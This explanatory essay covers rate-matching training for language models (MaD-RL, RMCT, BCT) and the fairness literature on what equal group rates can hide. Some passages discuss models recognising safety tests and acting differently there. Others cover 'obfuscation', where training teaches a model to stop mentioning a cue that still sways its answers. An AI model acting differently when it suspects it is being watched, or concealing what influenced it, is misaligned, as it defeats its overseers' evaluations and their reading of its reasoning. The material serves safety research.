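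The companies behind many commercial scores keep their formulas and training data secret, so outsiders often see only the outcomes. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) shows that outcomes can be enough for an audit. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides the selection rate for each category of sex and race by the rate for the most selected category. If 40 of 100 Hispanic women get an interview and the most selected category has a rate of 50%, the "impact ratio" for Hispanic women is 0.8. The employer must publish these figures.

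In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement of the underlying law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The criticisms included poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. Evidently, even when a measure is easy to calculate, an authority still needs to check that employers calculate it.

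### Turning a frequency into a reward

Training a model to match a frequency is harder than auditing the frequency, because ordinary training computes a loss for each example and a rate can only be measured over many. Yaghini, Cebere and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty with classifiers in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, because standard methods for protecting the privacy of training data rely on handling each example separately. With a language model, a developer can sample many responses to one prompt and reward or penalise each for its contribution to the group's overall frequencies.

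Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, work out how to assign that credit. A function $f(y)$ sorts each response $y$ into one of several categories, for instance by the language it is written in. Let $P_\pi(z)$ be the probability that the model's response falls in category $z$, and $P^*(z)$ the probability that the developer wants. Training should reduce the squared gap

$$L = \frac{1}{2} \sum_z \big(P_\pi(z) - P^*(z)\big)^2$$

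To reduce $L$, one moves the model's parameters in the direction of the negative gradient:

$$-\nabla L = \sum_z \big(P^*(z) - P_\pi(z)\big)\, \nabla P_\pi(z)$$

The next step rewrites $\nabla P_\pi(z)$ as an average over responses. $P_\pi(z)$ is the sum of $\pi(y \mid x)$ over all responses in category $z$, and the gradient of any probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Therefore

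$$\nabla P_\pi(z) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(y) = z\}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{f(y) = z\}$ is 1 if the response belongs to category $z$ and 0 otherwise. Substituting this into the previous formula leaves only the term for the response's own category:

$$-\nabla L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\big(P^*(f(y)) - P_\pi(f(y))\big)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

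Reinforcement learning already multiplies $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ by the reward for each response, so reducing the squared gap only requires setting the reward to the target frequency of the response's category minus that category's actual frequency. MaD-RL estimates the actual frequency by counting how often the category occurs in a group of sampled responses.

Suppose the developer wants solutions spread evenly over five languages, so each has a target of 0.2. In a group of 16 responses, 8 are in English, 4 in Spanish, 3 in Chinese, 1 in French and none in Hindi. Each English response gets a reward of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.30, each Spanish one −0.05, each Chinese one about +0.01 and the French one about +0.14. Training shifts probability from English towards French. It does not directly raise the probability of Hindi, because there is no Hindi response to reward.

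The same reasoning works for other measures of the distance between the two distributions. The reward for category $z$ is minus the derivative of the distance with respect to $P_\pi(z)$, plus any constant. The constant has no effect on average because the probabilities sum to one. Kulkarni and colleagues derive rewards for three alternatives to the squared gap: forward KL, which is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^* \,\|\, P_\pi)$; reverse KL, which swaps the two distributions; and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of $P^*$ and $P_\pi$ from their midpoint $M = (P^* + P_\pi)/2$. The last two columns give the rewards for the French and English responses in the example.

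| Distance | Reward for category $z$ | French (1 of 16) | English (8 of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gap | $P^*(z) - P_\pi(z)$ | +0.14 | −0.30 |
| Forward KL | $P^*(z)/P_\pi(z) - 1$ | +2.20 | −0.60 |
| Reverse KL | $\log P^*(z) - \log P_\pi(z)$ | +1.16 | −0.92 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\frac{1}{2}(\log M(z) - \log P_\pi(z))$ | +0.37 | −0.18 |

Under the squared gap, the reward for the French response never exceeds 0.2, however rare French becomes, while the forward KL reward grows without limit. But estimating the KL and Jensen–Shannon rewards from a small group introduces a bias. Reverse KL also breaks down if the target for a category is exactly zero, so Kulkarni and colleagues replace the zero with a small positive number.

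What is counted determines which condition the model is trained to meet. Counting separately for each prompt trains the model towards the target mixture on every prompt. MaD-RL can also pool the counts over a batch of prompts, which only requires the mixture to be right on average. A model could then meet the target by answering all the algebra questions in French and all the geometry questions in Hindi.

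### How well the method hits its target

Kulkarni and colleagues first tested the rewards on a task where accuracy could not interfere. A small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had to name one of five correct options, such as one of the five oceans. Forward KL came closest to the target distribution in all 16 comparisons, and the squared gap came last in 14. When the prompt listed the options and the target was uniform, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence on new topics was 0.047 for forward KL and 0.090 for the squared gap, where 0 is a perfect match and the maximum is about 0.69. However, forward KL produced more answers outside the list, 1.9% compared with 0.7% for the squared gap.

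The main experiments combined a target mixture with a reward for correct answers. The model solved school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH) in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi or French, and programming problems (CodeContests) in Python, C++, Java, Go or JavaScript. The prompts did not specify a language, and the original model almost always used English or Python, so Kulkarni and colleagues first fine-tuned it on correct solutions in all five languages.

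Training for correctness alone undid this variety. The model drifted towards Chinese on GSM8K, Spanish on MATH and Python on CodeContests. Every MaD-RL setting with a uniform target stayed closer to uniform than the best of these runs. A second target excluded two languages (English and Chinese, or Python and C++) and divided the responses equally among the other three. This target was harder to hit, and the choice of reward mattered more. The accuracy ranges below cover the medians for all four rewards and both targets.

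| | GSM8K | MATH | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, trained for correctness only (%) | 86.7 | 46.7 | 37.9 |
| Accuracy, trained with MaD-RL (%) | 80.2–84.0 | 38.1–45.4 | 31.7–35.2 |
| Divergence from second target, squared gap | 0.0218 | 0.0291 | 0.0949 |
| Divergence from second target, reverse KL | 0.0064 | 0.0065 | 0.0059 |

A model that still wrote a quarter of its programs in Python or C++ and spread the rest evenly over the other three languages would have a divergence of about 0.096, close to the result for the squared gap. For reverse KL, the corresponding share of Python and C++ programs is less than 2%.

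Median accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with training for correctness alone. Some of this loss probably comes from the targets, which move the model away from languages it handles well. Kulkarni and colleagues could not separate this effect from others, because the model chose which problems to solve in which language. Accuracy ranged from 0.2 points lower to 10.4 points higher than that of the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning.

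A developer who wants a model to ignore a cue demands less of it, since the target is the model's own behaviour on another prompt. This training may therefore reduce accuracy less. Imran and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy when they trained this way, but they measured it on questions so hard that their models got most of them wrong anyway.

MaD-RL also failed outright in some runs, where a language that should have been common fell below 2% of responses. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each response's reward with the average for its group. If all 16 responses in a group are in the same language, they all earn the same reward for matching the mixture, so the comparison cancels it and nothing in the reward brings the missing languages back.

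### Taking the target from another prompt

In MaD-RL the developer writes the target down. Imran and colleagues measure it from the model's own behaviour instead. Their method, rate matching consistency training (RMCT), repeats the following steps:

1. Take a set $\mathcal{X}$ of related inputs, such as a question with and without a user's suggestion, and designate some of them as the reference subset $\mathcal{X}_{\text{ref}}$.
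2. Sample $N$ responses to each input.
3. Apply a trait classifier $T(x, y)$ to each response $y$.
4. Estimate the rate $p_x$ for each input by averaging $T$ over its $N$ responses.
5. Combine the rates of the reference inputs into a target $p_{\text{ref}}$, for example by taking their mean or their minimum.
6. Reward the responses to the other inputs for bringing their rate closer to the target, and update the model.

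The reward follows from the squared gap $\frac{1}{2}(p_x - p_{\text{ref}})^2$. If the target stays fixed during the update, the negative gradient is $-(p_x - p_{\text{ref}})\,\nabla p_x$. Because $p_x$ is the probability of a response with $T = 1$, the same identity as before gives

$$\nabla p_x = \mathbb{E}_y[T\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)] = \mathbb{E}_y[(T - p_x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

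The second equality holds because subtracting a constant from the reward makes no difference on average. The reward for each response is therefore

$$r = -(p_x - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p_x)$$

Suppose a model agrees with the user's suggestion in 70% of its responses to the cued prompt, and the target is 40%. A response that agrees receives a reward of −0.3 × 0.3 = −0.09, and one that does not agree receives −0.3 × (−0.7) = +0.21. In a group of ten responses, seven of which agree, the rewards sum to zero, but training still makes agreement less likely.

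To follow the update itself, imagine a model with a single parameter $\theta$, which agrees with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$. The gradient of the log-probability is then $T - p_x$, so the average update direction is

$$0.7 \times (-0.09) \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.21 \times (-0.7) = -0.063$$

At a rate of 0.7, $\theta$ is about 0.847. A step of size 5 lowers it by 0.315 to 0.532, and the rate drops to 0.63. The next step is smaller because the gap has shrunk to 0.23, and at a rate of 0.4 every reward is zero. (GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so the steps in real training do not shrink so smoothly.)

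MaD-RL's squared-gap reward would be −0.3 for a response that agrees and +0.3 for one that does not. The difference is 0.6, compared with 0.3 under RMCT, so the two methods push in the same direction and differ only by a factor of two.

The choice of reference subset decides who moves towards whom. In the directional variant, the only one that Imran and colleagues tested, the clean prompt is the reference and the cued prompt moves towards it. In the symmetric variant every input belongs to the reference subset, and all the rates move towards a common value. (This requires rewarding the reference inputs too, whereas the formula in the paper rewards only the others.)

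The result of matching depends heavily on how the reference rates are combined. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 2% of the time in English, 25% in Zulu and 30% in Swahili. The mean is 19%, so matching it would make the model much less safe in English. Matching the minimum would bring the Zulu and Swahili rates down towards 2%.

The reference can also drift, because training the shared model on one prompt may change its behaviour on another. Imran and colleagues describe an optional anchor reward, $-(p_x - p_x^{(0)})(T - p_x)$, which pulls the rate on each reference input back to its value before training, $p_x^{(0)}$. They did not use it because the suggested option in their experiments was a random wrong answer and nothing in the clean prompt singled it out.

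### Inputs that call for different responses

Imran and colleagues argue for matching rates partly because many unwanted features cannot be deleted from a prompt. A model may recognise a safety test from its format, its tone or an implausible scenario, and no edit is sure to remove every sign. That leaves no clean prompt whose response the model could copy. With the symmetric variant, a developer could write several versions of a task that look more or less like tests and train the model to break the rules equally often in all of them.

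Other inputs differ in ways the response should reflect. If two software tools expect commands in different formats, copying a response from one prompt to the other would teach the model to issue commands that fail. A question in French should get an answer in French even if the reference prompt is in English. In both cases the developer can still match the rate of a chosen outcome, such as deleting a file without permission or refusing a request. The method can also compare different ways of responding to one question, such as reasoning in different languages.

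Matching rates also doesn't constrain the model's reasoning. BCT's targets never mention the cue, so training on them discourages the model from mentioning it even when it has influenced the answer. RMCT gives the same reward to any two responses with the same trait, whatever reasoning led to them. In the experiments of Imran and colleagues, the models mostly continued to mention the cue after RMCT. This matters to developers who read a model's reasoning to find out why it acted as it did.

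This freedom is limited when nearly every sampled response that mentions the cue also follows it, because a penalty for following the cue is then in effect a penalty for mentioning it. Imran and colleagues therefore recommend defining traits by outcomes, such as the final answer, and never by the reasoning. They acknowledge evidence that rewarding outputs alone can still change the reasoning indirectly. Because the rewards are added together, a developer could include a separate reward for mentioning the cue.

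### The cost of counting

RMCT needs many responses because it has to estimate a rate for every prompt. Imran and colleagues trained on 64 questions, each with a clean and a cued version, and sampled 128 responses to each version, for a total of 16,384. Their BCT runs used 4,096 training examples, half of them ordinary instructions. But BCT needed at least 2,000 questions to reduce the effect of the cue significantly, while RMCT did so with 64. RMCT is therefore better suited to cases where good prompts are scarce and computing power is plentiful.

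Sampling fewer responses would make the estimates much noisier. If the true rate is 0.4, an estimate from 128 responses has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. With 16 responses it is about 12 points, enough to hide many real gaps. Because each response also contributes to the estimate used to score it, the gradient has a small systematic error, roughly proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of responses sampled.

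Rare behaviours are a harder problem because a trait that appears once in a thousand responses will be absent from a sample of 128 about 88% of the time. When that happens, the observed rate is zero and $T - p_x$ is zero for every response, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. MaD-RL has the same weakness, which is most serious for behaviours that are rare but catastrophic.

The other main cost is that the developer must name the trait in advance. If the trait is picking the suggested option B, for example, the reward ignores the shift from A to C on the question about the atmosphere. RMCT can catch this if the trait takes more than two values. The developer treats each option as a separate yes-or-no trait and sums the rewards:

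$$r = -\sum_k (p_{x,k} - p_{\text{ref},k})(T_k - p_{x,k})$$

where $T_k$ is 1 if the response picks option $k$, and $p_{x,k}$ and $p_{\text{ref},k}$ are the observed and target rates for that option. On that question, the cue lowered the rate of A from 0.75 to 0.30 and raised that of C from 0.05 to 0.50. A response to the cued prompt now earns +0.54 for A, +0.09 for B and −0.36 for C, so training moves probability from C back to A.

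For numerical scores, Imran and colleagues apply the same idea to every possible threshold, measuring how often the score falls below it. This matches the whole distribution of scores, not just the mean. Both extensions depend on a classifier or a score that captures what matters. A multiple-choice question comes with a complete list of answers, but for an essay or a long conversation somebody has to decide which properties to measure, and the reward does not directly constrain the others.

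## What equal rates across groups can hide: the evidence from fairness

Researchers trained classifiers for equal rates across groups long before anyone tried it with language models, so most of the evidence about what can go wrong comes from fairness research. A group's rate is an average over people, and the recurring problem is that a classifier can reach the same average by treating those people very differently.

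### Equal rates and unfair decisions

Dwork and colleagues describe three ways a company can satisfy statistical parity between a minority group $S$ and everyone else but still treat members of $S$ badly. One of these, which they call reduced utility, results from ignorance. Suppose the most talented students in $S$ tend to study engineering and the less talented ones finance, while the reverse is true in the rest of the population. An employer that looks for finance graduates will then hire the strongest candidates from outside $S$ but the weaker ones from $S$, even if it hires from both groups at the same rate.

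In the self-fulfilling prophecy, a company deliberately selects unqualified members of $S$ so that their poor results later seem to justify discrimination. Dwork and colleagues mention a variant in hiring, where auditors check that firms interview enough minority candidates, but the firms take less care to invite the best ones. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a job, and 20 in each group are qualified. The firm interviews the 20 qualified applicants from outside $S$ and 20 unqualified applicants from $S$. Both groups have a 20% interview rate, but the firm then hires nobody from $S$.

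Subset targeting is possible because parity for $S$ as a whole does not guarantee parity for parts of $S$. An advertiser could advertise a product to the members of $S$ who are most likely to want it, and to people outside $S$ who almost certainly do not. Both groups see the advertisement at equal rates, but nearly everyone who clicks on it belongs to $S$.

Equalised odds, a better group measure proposed by Hardt and colleagues, can catch some of these cases because it compares qualified applicants in one group with qualified applicants in the other. In the hiring example, the firm interviews 100% of qualified applicants outside $S$ and 0% of those inside it. But to calculate these rates, an auditor must know who was qualified, including among the people the firm never interviewed.

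### Equal by race, equal by sex

Equalised odds also fails if the auditor checks too few groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a population split evenly by race and sex, and a classifier that accepts only black men and white women:

| Share accepted | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
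| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier satisfies statistical parity by race and by sex, yet it rejects every black woman and every white man. If half the people in each combination of race and sex are qualified, it also satisfies equalised odds by race and by sex. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. The differences cancel out in the same way when a cue raises a rate on one question and lowers it equally on another.

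This can happen unintentionally. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises later experiments in which common fairness methods often met their constraints for each attribute separately but substantially violated them for combinations of attributes.

### When treating similar people alike equalises the groups

Individual fairness, which gives similar people similar chances, sometimes produces equal group rates as a by-product. To see when, imagine matching the members of $S$ with the members of another group $T$. Let $h(x, y)$ be the share of the matching that pairs person $x$ in $S$ with person $y$ in $T$, and let $p(x)$ be the chance that $x$ receives the favourable outcome. The gap between the two groups' rates is then an average over the matched pairs:

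$$p_S - p_T = \sum_{x,y} h(x,y)\,\big(p(x) - p(y)\big) \le \sum_{x,y} h(x,y)\, d(x,y)$$

The inequality is the individual fairness condition applied to each pair. It holds for every possible matching, including the one with the smallest average distance between paired people, and that average is the earthmover distance. The gap between the groups therefore cannot exceed the earthmover distance, and some individually fair classifier reaches this limit if no two people are more than distance 1 apart.

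Suppose a lender's customers fall into two clusters, one with low credit scores and one with high. Two people are at distance 0 if they share a cluster and 1 if they don't. If 10% of each group have low scores, everyone in $S$ can be matched with someone in the other group at distance 0. The earthmover distance between the groups is then zero, so every individually fair classifier gives them equal rates.

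Dwork and colleagues consider a less convenient population, which for 1,000 people looks like this:

| | Low scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|
| Group $S$ | 90 | 10 |
| Group $T$ | 90 | 810 |

Now 90% of $S$ but only 10% of $T$ have low scores, so any matching must pair at least 80% of $S$ with people in the other cluster. The earthmover distance is 0.8. A lender that offers its best loan only to people with high scores treats everyone in a cluster alike, but it offers that loan to 10% of $S$ and 90% of $T$.

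Dwork and colleagues imagine a hostile lender that exploits this by replacing the ordinary offer to the low-score cluster with a message designed to drive customers away. It would lose 90% of its customers in $S$ and only 10% of those in $T$, without treating any two similar people differently. A lender can therefore discriminate between groups even if it treats similar people alike, or between individuals even if its rates are equal across groups.

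Requiring both conditions makes the classifier useless here. If people with low scores get the good offer with probability $q_0$ and people with high scores get it with probability $q_1$, the rate of good offers is $0.9q_0 + 0.1q_1$ for $S$ and $0.1q_0 + 0.9q_1$ for $T$. These rates are equal only if $q_0 = q_1$, so the lender must ignore credit scores.

Dwork and colleagues suggest a compromise that keeps parity but relaxes the individual condition between members of different groups. It matches members of $S$ with members of $T$ so that matched people are as similar as possible on average, then gives each member of $S$ the weighted average of their matches' treatment. In this example, a low-scoring member of $S$ is matched with low-scoring members of $T$ with weight 1/9 and with high-scoring ones with weight 8/9. That person gets the good offer 89% of the time, while a member of $T$ with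 the same score never does. Both groups get the good offer 90% of the time, and within each group similar people still have similar chances.

### How deep the conflict goes

Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, study when numerical predictions can meet both conditions and still be useful. They consider only corrections with the smallest squared error for a given level of parity, which rules out giving everyone the same score. A strict version of individual fairness requires the difference between two people's predictions to be at most a constant times the difference in their qualifications. Xu and Strohmer prove that, under mild assumptions, this requirement conflicts with any such correction unless parity held before the correction.

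A looser version requires only that people whose qualifications differ by less than $\epsilon$ get predictions that differ by less than $\delta$. If $\epsilon < \delta$, the classifier can always move part of the way towards parity. For example, suppose two groups of equal size have scores spread in the same way around averages of 50 and 60. Full parity with the least squared error raises the first group's predictions by 5 points and lowers the second's by 5, so two people who both scored 55 get predictions of 60 and 50. The strict version forbids any difference between their predictions. With $\epsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 8$, the looser version lets each group move by 3 points, which narrows the gap between the averages from 10 to 4.

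Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that conflicts like this usually come from unstated assumptions. He imagines a college admissions panel that concludes discrimination lowers one group's entrance exam scores by 100 points. The panel could require parity between the groups, or it could treat a score of 1500 from the disadvantaged group as equal to 1600 from the other. Both measures express the same belief. If the panel thought the difference came from personal choices, it would have no reason to adopt either.

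This seems right about the values at stake, and it fits the mathematics, because adjusting the scores brings the groups closer together and so reduces the earthmover distance. But a panel that has settled on a metric may still find the groups far apart under it, and must then choose between equal treatment of individuals and equal group measures. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, discuss this choice for COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Replacing a single threshold with a separate one for each group can equalise group measures, but defendants with equal scores may then be treated differently. The paper proposes allowing a small difference in false negative rates between groups rather than requiring exact equality.

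### Whether counterfactual fairness is just parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity, also called statistical parity. Counterfactual fairness compares each person with the same person had their race been different.

Half of their argument is fairly uncontroversial. If predictions depend only on background factors that have the same distribution in every racial group, the predictions do too. Kusner and colleagues had already given conditions under which counterfactual fairness implies parity, though it does not in every causal model.

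*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies parity in a famous admissions case, assuming that no hidden factor influences both an applicant's sex and the other variables. The University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than of men, largely because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Since parity fails in this case, counterfactual fairness also fails under the paper's assumption, even if every department treated men and women alike.

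The other half is disputed. Rosenblatt and Witter claim that a trivial modification makes any predictor that satisfies parity counterfactually fair. They declare the predictor's own output to be the person's background factor and define a new predictor that returns this factor. In the resulting causal model, changing a person's race does not change the factor or, therefore, the prediction.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, objects that this confuses a mathematical construct with a real cause. Silva's counterexample uses a score $X$ that is normally distributed in each of two groups, with mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $\sigma_A$ in group $A$. The predictor measures how far a person is above or below the average of their own group:

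$$\hat{Y} = \frac{X - \mu_A}{\sigma_A}$$

$\hat{Y}$ has the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. For someone in group 0 with $\hat{Y} = 2$, the prediction they would have received in group 1 depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the scores that one person would get in the two worlds. If the two scores are jointly normal, this counterfactual prediction has mean $2\rho$ and variance $1 - \rho^2$. The predictor is counterfactually fair if $\rho = 1$, since the counterfactual prediction is then also 2, but not if $\rho = 0.5$, when it averages 1. No data can determine $\rho$, because nobody observes the same person in both worlds.

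One of the simple algorithms that Rosenblatt and Witter recommend uses this formula, apart from a rescaling. They acknowledge an earlier result that parity does not imply counterfactual fairness once somebody has specified the causal model, but explain that they consider the case where they can choose the model. Silva is therefore right that equal rates do not establish counterfactual fairness. But the construction is a useful warning, since a company allowed to choose its own causal model could use it to certify any predictor with equal rates as counterfactually fair.

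When the cue is a sentence in a prompt, developers don't need a causal model, because they can run the language model with and without that sentence.

### Arbitrary decisions behind good group measures

Good results on group measures can also hide decisions that depend on chance. Training a classifier involves random choices, controlled by a number called the seed. Changing the seed usually produces a classifier that is about as accurate but decides differently about some people. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, tested whether enforcing group fairness makes this problem worse.

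In one experiment, they trained ten classifiers with different seeds on records from Brazil's college entrance exam, then applied several standard methods for equalising error rates between racial groups. The gap, measured as the average of the differences in true and false positive rates, fell from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. Although this is an excellent result by the usual measures, two of the methods made the scores much more dependent on the seed for about half of the people. In another task, predicting students' performance, about half of the students got consistent predictions after the correction, but for 20% the prediction was close to a coin toss.

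A fairness constraint can increase disagreement among the acceptable classifiers, even though it rules some classifiers out. Long and colleagues show this with an example in which a classifier accepts everyone above some threshold, and the most accurate threshold is 0. That threshold has a gap of 0.15 between the groups, so a limit of 0.1 rules it out. Two thresholds then tie for best, with the same accuracy and the same gap, and people who fall between them are accepted under the lower one and rejected under the higher one.

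They also prove that equal accuracy across groups does not limit the disagreement. For any error rate $\epsilon$, there are $m$ classifiers that are equally accurate in every group but give conflicting decisions to a share $\min(1, m\epsilon)$ of the population. With an error rate of 5%, 20 classifiers are enough to give everyone conflicting decisions, because each can err on a different 5% of people.

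The side effect does not always occur. Classifiers corrected by a third method agreed on 90% of people in the Brazilian data. Averaging the scores of several classifiers also helps. With 30 classifiers per average, the scores varied no more with the seed than they had before the correction, and the gap between groups stayed small.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, found a similar problem without applying any fairness method. They trained 101 classifiers on resampled versions of the COMPAS data and measured self-consistency, the probability that two of the classifiers agree about a given person. A value of 1 means they all agree, and 0.5 means they are evenly split. About half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, equivalent to a vote of roughly 82 to 19, and nearly a quarter had one close to 0.5. Yet the average differences in error rates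 between racial groups were fairly small.

Their remedy is to withhold a decision when the classifiers disagree too much. On a census dataset, nearly 40% of the withheld decisions would have been wrong, compared with 8% of the rest. But requiring a self-consistency of at least 0.75 would mean withholding a decision from almost half of the people in the COMPAS data.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem varies widely. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studied sets of similarly accurate models with low group disparities and found that nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from every model. The models disagreed mostly about people close to the decision threshold. They may have agreed this often because they had to satisfy monotonicity constraints, under which raising a given input can only move the prediction in one direction.

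Researchers also disagree about whether arbitrary predictions affect some demographic groups more than others. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites several studies that found such differences, including work by Cooper and colleagues, but Cooper and colleagues report that the differences were rare in their experiments. The group measures may also be unstable. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites work showing that design and evaluation choices can give one model very different fairness scores, which would let a company pick a flattering one.

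Individual fairness would not solve this problem either, because it compares people under a single classifier, and here two classifiers give the same person different decisions.

### How averages hide rare behaviour

Many of these failures come down to the same arithmetic. If subgroup $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the population and has a gap of $\Delta_g$, the overall gap is

$$\Delta = \sum_g w_g \Delta_g$$

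Subgroup gaps with opposite signs cancel in a group's overall rate, as in the gerrymandering example. A large gap in a small subgroup affects that rate only in proportion to the subgroup's share of the group.

If a cue raises the rate of some behaviour from 10% to 60%, but only on 1% of prompts, the average rises from 10% to 10.5%. A developer would need about 58,000 responses with the cue and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting this change at the 5% significance level. A developer who knew which prompts to examine could detect it with a few dozen responses.

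Behaviour that is rare everywhere is also hard to rule out. If a trait occurs with probability $p$, the chance that none of $n$ independent responses shows it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with never having seen the trait. Imran and colleagues sampled 128 responses for each prompt, which makes that rate 2.3%.

Estimating a rate to within a fixed margin can take far more. Kearns and colleagues use a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an observed rate $\hat{p}$ is off by $\alpha$ or more:

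$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat{p} - p| \ge \alpha\,\big] \le 2e^{-2\alpha^2 n}$$

The table shows how many responses each goal requires at 95% confidence.

| Goal | Responses needed |
|---|---|
| Show that a trait never seen has a rate below 1% | 299 |
| Show that a trait never seen has a rate below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Show that a trait never seen has a rate below 0.01% | 29,956 |
| Guarantee an estimate of any rate to within 1 percentage point | 18,445 |
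| Guarantee an estimate of any rate to within 0.1 percentage points | 1,844,440 |

The last two figures are pessimistic for rare traits, because Hoeffding's inequality also has to hold for rates near 50%, where estimates are noisiest. But even a direct comparison needs about 23,500 responses in each condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 2 in 1,000.

### Equal rates for many subgroups, or for every prompt

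The natural reply is to keep equal rates as the target but require them for many more groups. Kearns and colleagues do this for every group $g$ in a large collection, with the condition

$$\alpha(g)\,\beta(g) \le \gamma$$

where $\alpha(g)$ is the group's share of the population, $\beta(g)$ is the difference between its rate and the overall rate, and $\gamma$ is the permitted unfairness. With $\gamma = 0.01$, a group that makes up half the population may differ from the overall rate by 2 percentage points and a group of 10% by 10 points. A group of 1% may differ by any amount at all. The condition discounts small groups because their rates are hard to estimate, so it catches gerrymandering among large subgroups but can still miss severe harm to a small one.

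The collection cannot include every possible group, since any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider groups that simple rules can define, such as combinations of attributes. Wu and colleagues mention surveys in which just three attributes produce 840 combinations, with 6 options for religion, 7 for race and 20 for country of origin.

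The amount of data is not the main obstacle. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define about a million groups. By Hoeffding's inequality, a sample of about 88,000 people is enough to estimate, for all of these groups at once, the share of the population that is both in the group and accepted, to within one percentage point. This is less than five times the number needed for a single group.

Finding the worst group without checking them all is harder. Kearns and colleagues show that this is equivalent to learning to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If a group has an unusual acceptance rate, knowing who belongs to it helps predict who will be accepted. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can solve this problem in every case, but ordinary machine learning methods often do well in practice.

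Their training method is a game between two algorithms. In each round, an auditor searches for the group with the largest weighted gap, and a learner then trains a new classifier with a penalty for the gaps found so far. They tested it by predicting which of 1,994 American communities had high rates of violent crime, with groups defined by 18 attributes, mostly about race. They measured the false positive rate, the share of low-crime communities that the classifier labels as high-crime.

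With a permitted unfairness of about 0.025, the classifier had an error rate of about 12%. Removing all the unfairness that the auditor could find raised the error rate to about 21%. Labelling every community as low-crime would give 30%, so the fairest classifier lost half of its advantage over this trivial rule. These figures come from the training data, so they show how much the constraint raised the error rate there, but not how well the constraint would hold for new communities. The final classifier also picks at random among the classifiers from all the rounds, so a decision can again depend on chance.

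Language models allow a finer division because a developer can run the same prompt as often as needed. The rate-matching method of Imran and colleagues already matches rates separately for each question, so a rise on one question cannot offset a fall on another.

The drawback is that each prompt needs its own sample. A developer would need 2,995 responses to a prompt, none of them showing the trait, to show that the trait's rate on that prompt is below 0.1%. For the 128 prompts that Imran and colleagues trained on, the total would be 383,360 responses. Pooling similar prompts would reduce this number, but shifts in opposite directions within a pool could then cancel again.

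## What identical responses can hide

Training on whole responses stops opposite changes from cancelling out, but a model can still lower its loss in ways the developer did not intend. It can stop mentioning a cue that still affects its answers, or become consistent only on the training pairs.

### How clean answers teach silence

On the question about the atmosphere, an untrained model might write that it will trust the user's suggestion, and then pick B. The answer is wrong, but anyone who reads the reasoning can see why the model picked it.

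BCT would train this model to copy an answer it wrote for the clean prompt. That answer cannot refer to the user's suggestion, because the clean prompt does not contain one. Training on it therefore teaches the model not to mention the cue as well as not to follow it. If the model stopped following the cue entirely, its silence would be harmless, since there would be no influence to report. In practice, BCT usually only weakens the cue's influence. Imran and colleagues call it "obfuscation" when the model stops mentioning the cue but is still influenced by it.

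A simplified calculation shows how much of the loss can come from mentions alone. Reduce each response to two features, whether it mentions the cue and whether it picks B. Let $s$ be the probability that a response to the cued prompt does not mention the cue, $q$ the rate of picking B among those silent responses, and $p$ the rate of picking B on the clean prompt. Since no target mentions the cue, the KL divergence that BCT minimises splits into two terms:

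$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = -\log s + \left[\,p \log \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \log \frac{1-p}{1-q}\,\right]$$

Suppose the model picks B in 5% of its clean responses and 40% of its cued ones, and mentions the cue in half of the cued ones regardless of its answer. The loss term for mentioning the cue is about 0.69, and the term for the answer is about 0.33. The model could remove two thirds of the loss by never mentioning the cue, while still picking B 40% of the time. Further training should reduce the rest, but the two terms need not fall together.

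OPCT applies the same pressure, because the frozen copy that scores the response is not given the cue and so assigns low probability to any mention of it.

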